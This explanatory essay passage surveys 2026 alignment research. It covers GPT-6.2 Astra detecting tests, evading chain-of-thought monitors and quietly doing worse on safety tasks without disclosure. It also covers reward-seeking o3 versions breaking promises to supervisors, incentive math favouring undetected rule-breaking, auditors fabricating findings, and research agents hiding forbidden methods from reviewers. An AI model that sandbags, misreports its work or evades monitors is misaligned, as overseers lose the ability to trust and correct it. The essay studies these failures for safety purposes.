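Astra also often recognises when it is being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, referred to being evaluated much more often than Sol's did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to Astra and concluded that this made its test results less informative.

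Developers also read the chain of thought to catch bad intentions, and Astra writes less of it. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, though mostly in tests that told them to try, and perhaps only on tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but because Astra is harder to check, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about its aims.

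### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, whereas Sol had shown essentially no gap. Astra didn't disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

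The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching other models to evade monitors. Astra may therefore have been acting on values its developers would partly endorse, which is very different from Agent-4's plotting in *AI 2027*. But anyone who hands safety research to AI needs to know when the work is poor, whatever the motive. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it can't rule out a larger gap in the next model.

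A gap of this size could matter in a race between safety and capabilities. In the earlier example, AI cut the remaining safety research to six months. If it were only 10/16 as productive on safety, that work would take

6 months × 16/10 = 9.6 months

That is twice the 4.8 months needed for dangerous capabilities. The real loss could be much smaller, because the share of items completed is a crude measure of research speed and Astra did worse on only some safety work.

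OpenAI could measure the gap because it had matched tasks with items that somebody could grade. A more capable model doing original research would be harder to catch, since nobody would know how good its work should have been.

### What training rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means working out what will score highly and then doing it. A model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing in the answers the tests expect, but solves the task properly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch the cheating. Such a model may be honest only as long as it expects somebody to check.

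Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to detect reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

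The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| What the model believed | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

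The difference between the rows grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both conditions, the late version mostly sided with the grader against the company's leaders. Even in the bottom row, it was honest largely because it thought honesty would score well.

The same thing happened with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, o3 sided more and more with the grader against users, leadership and the law, while its choices in disputes that didn't involve the grader changed little. Højmark and colleagues had first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

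These results mainly cover coding, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would remove reward-seeking, because a skilled reward-seeker scores as highly as an aligned model. But this kind of training may not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model can't overturn the original result, but it does make generalising from o3 to every model risky.

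Theory gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as companies broaden their training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

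Suppose a company runs a million training episodes. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets 100,000 episodes of practice if the company spreads them evenly over ten kinds, but only 1,000 if it spreads them over a thousand. The habit of asking what the grader wants gets a million either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also predicts that enough variety can make this habit dominant even if it starts out rare.

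Trying to do what the user means is also useful across tasks, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour the worse motive. Which motive training favours depends on how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. Better graders would make such mistakes rarer, but more capable systems will produce work that is harder to grade.

Imperfect monitors create a similar problem. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), an agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that completing the mission earns 10 points and getting caught costs 20. An agent that obeys the rules succeeds half the time, and one that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time:

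obeying the rules: 0.5 × 10 = 5

breaking them, with a 30% chance of getting caught: 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 3

breaking them, with a 10% chance of getting caught: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If training makes the agent better at avoiding the monitor, breaking the rules goes from a bad strategy to the best one. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but don't solve the problem. The analysis is about incentives, so it can't show how often this happens in real training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as increasingly like score-chasing, but still somewhat incoherent.

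Reinforcement learning can also teach good behaviour. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model on a broad range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the other models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

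### An assurance that depends on limited ability

Anthropic assesses the risk that its own models will act against people's interests and contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the summer of 2025. Anthropic rated it low for July 2026.

METR reviewed the newer assessment in October 2026, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Its best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than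 the public evidence suggested.

This review is reassuring about the models it covered, but its conclusion depends on their limited ability, so it will be harder to support as models improve. Suppose dangerous ability is two years away at the old pace of progress. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, it is one year away, and at ten times the old pace, it is about ten weeks away. Before then, Anthropic would need safeguards and alignment training good enough to support the same conclusion without relying on the models' limited ability.

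Some of the known weaknesses are ordinary mistakes that people can correct if they have time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and one instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also put a good deal of grading pressure on models' chain of thought, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals its intentions.

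AI could take over some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider how to use it reliably for oversight an unsolved problem, and they report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) planted unusual behaviour in some models and trained AI auditors to find it. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

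They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included models with nothing planted so that the auditors would learn not to raise false alarms. After this training, a small Claude model audited about as well as a much larger one. Finding planted behaviour is probably easier than finding an aim that a capable system is trying to hide. Rosu and Wang cite a test in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

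### Faults that a benchmark can measure

AI has already produced useful safety research on problems where results can be clearly scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). They looked for ways to fix these faults in open models with two to seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

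The agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher.

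The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the agents could revise a method after seeing its score. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts for each fault, so it partly reflects luck. The fixes also seem to have impaired instruction following, with scores falling in all ten cases and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities missed these drops because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

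Another experiment comes closer to an intelligence explosion, where a model has to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This early version had received only a small part of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on Sonnet 5's data, it scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment shows little about aligning a far more capable successor.

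Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more reward-seeking AI might. Chen and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result more accurately.

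### Research that nobody can score

Choosing which safety research to do is a different skill. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

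The best model was therefore only about two standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence that it could judge the proposals at all. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. A low score also doesn't show whether a model is unable to judge safety research or unwilling to. After OpenAI's experience with Astra, unwillingness is worth checking for, though nobody has shown that it applies here.

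Benchmarks made the problem easier for Chen and colleagues' agents in several ways. An agent didn't need good judgment about which idea would work, because it could try many and keep the one that scored best. The score also protected the developers from a bad or dishonest researcher, since a method that didn't work got a low score whoever proposed it. And each test was quick. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for three days, five agents would need

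150 / 5 × 3 = 90 days

to make 150 attempts, instead of two days. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to be slow in this way, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Faults that are new or rare may have no benchmark at all.

No benchmark can show directly whether a far more capable system would act against people once it could succeed, so developers would have to combine many indirect pieces of evidence into an overall judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI researchers could get this judgment badly wrong even if none of them was scheming, because copies of one model share training and methods and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that five checks each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

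0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003

or about one in three thousand. If they all share the same blind spot, it is still one in five.

People would struggle to catch such mistakes by reading the research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, in which a single run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. The models sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and nobody could easily predict when. In other cases they improved the score without achieving the purpose of the task.

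Developers can make more of the work measurable by building new benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This approach could work well for faults that somebody has already thought of and can safely provoke in a test.
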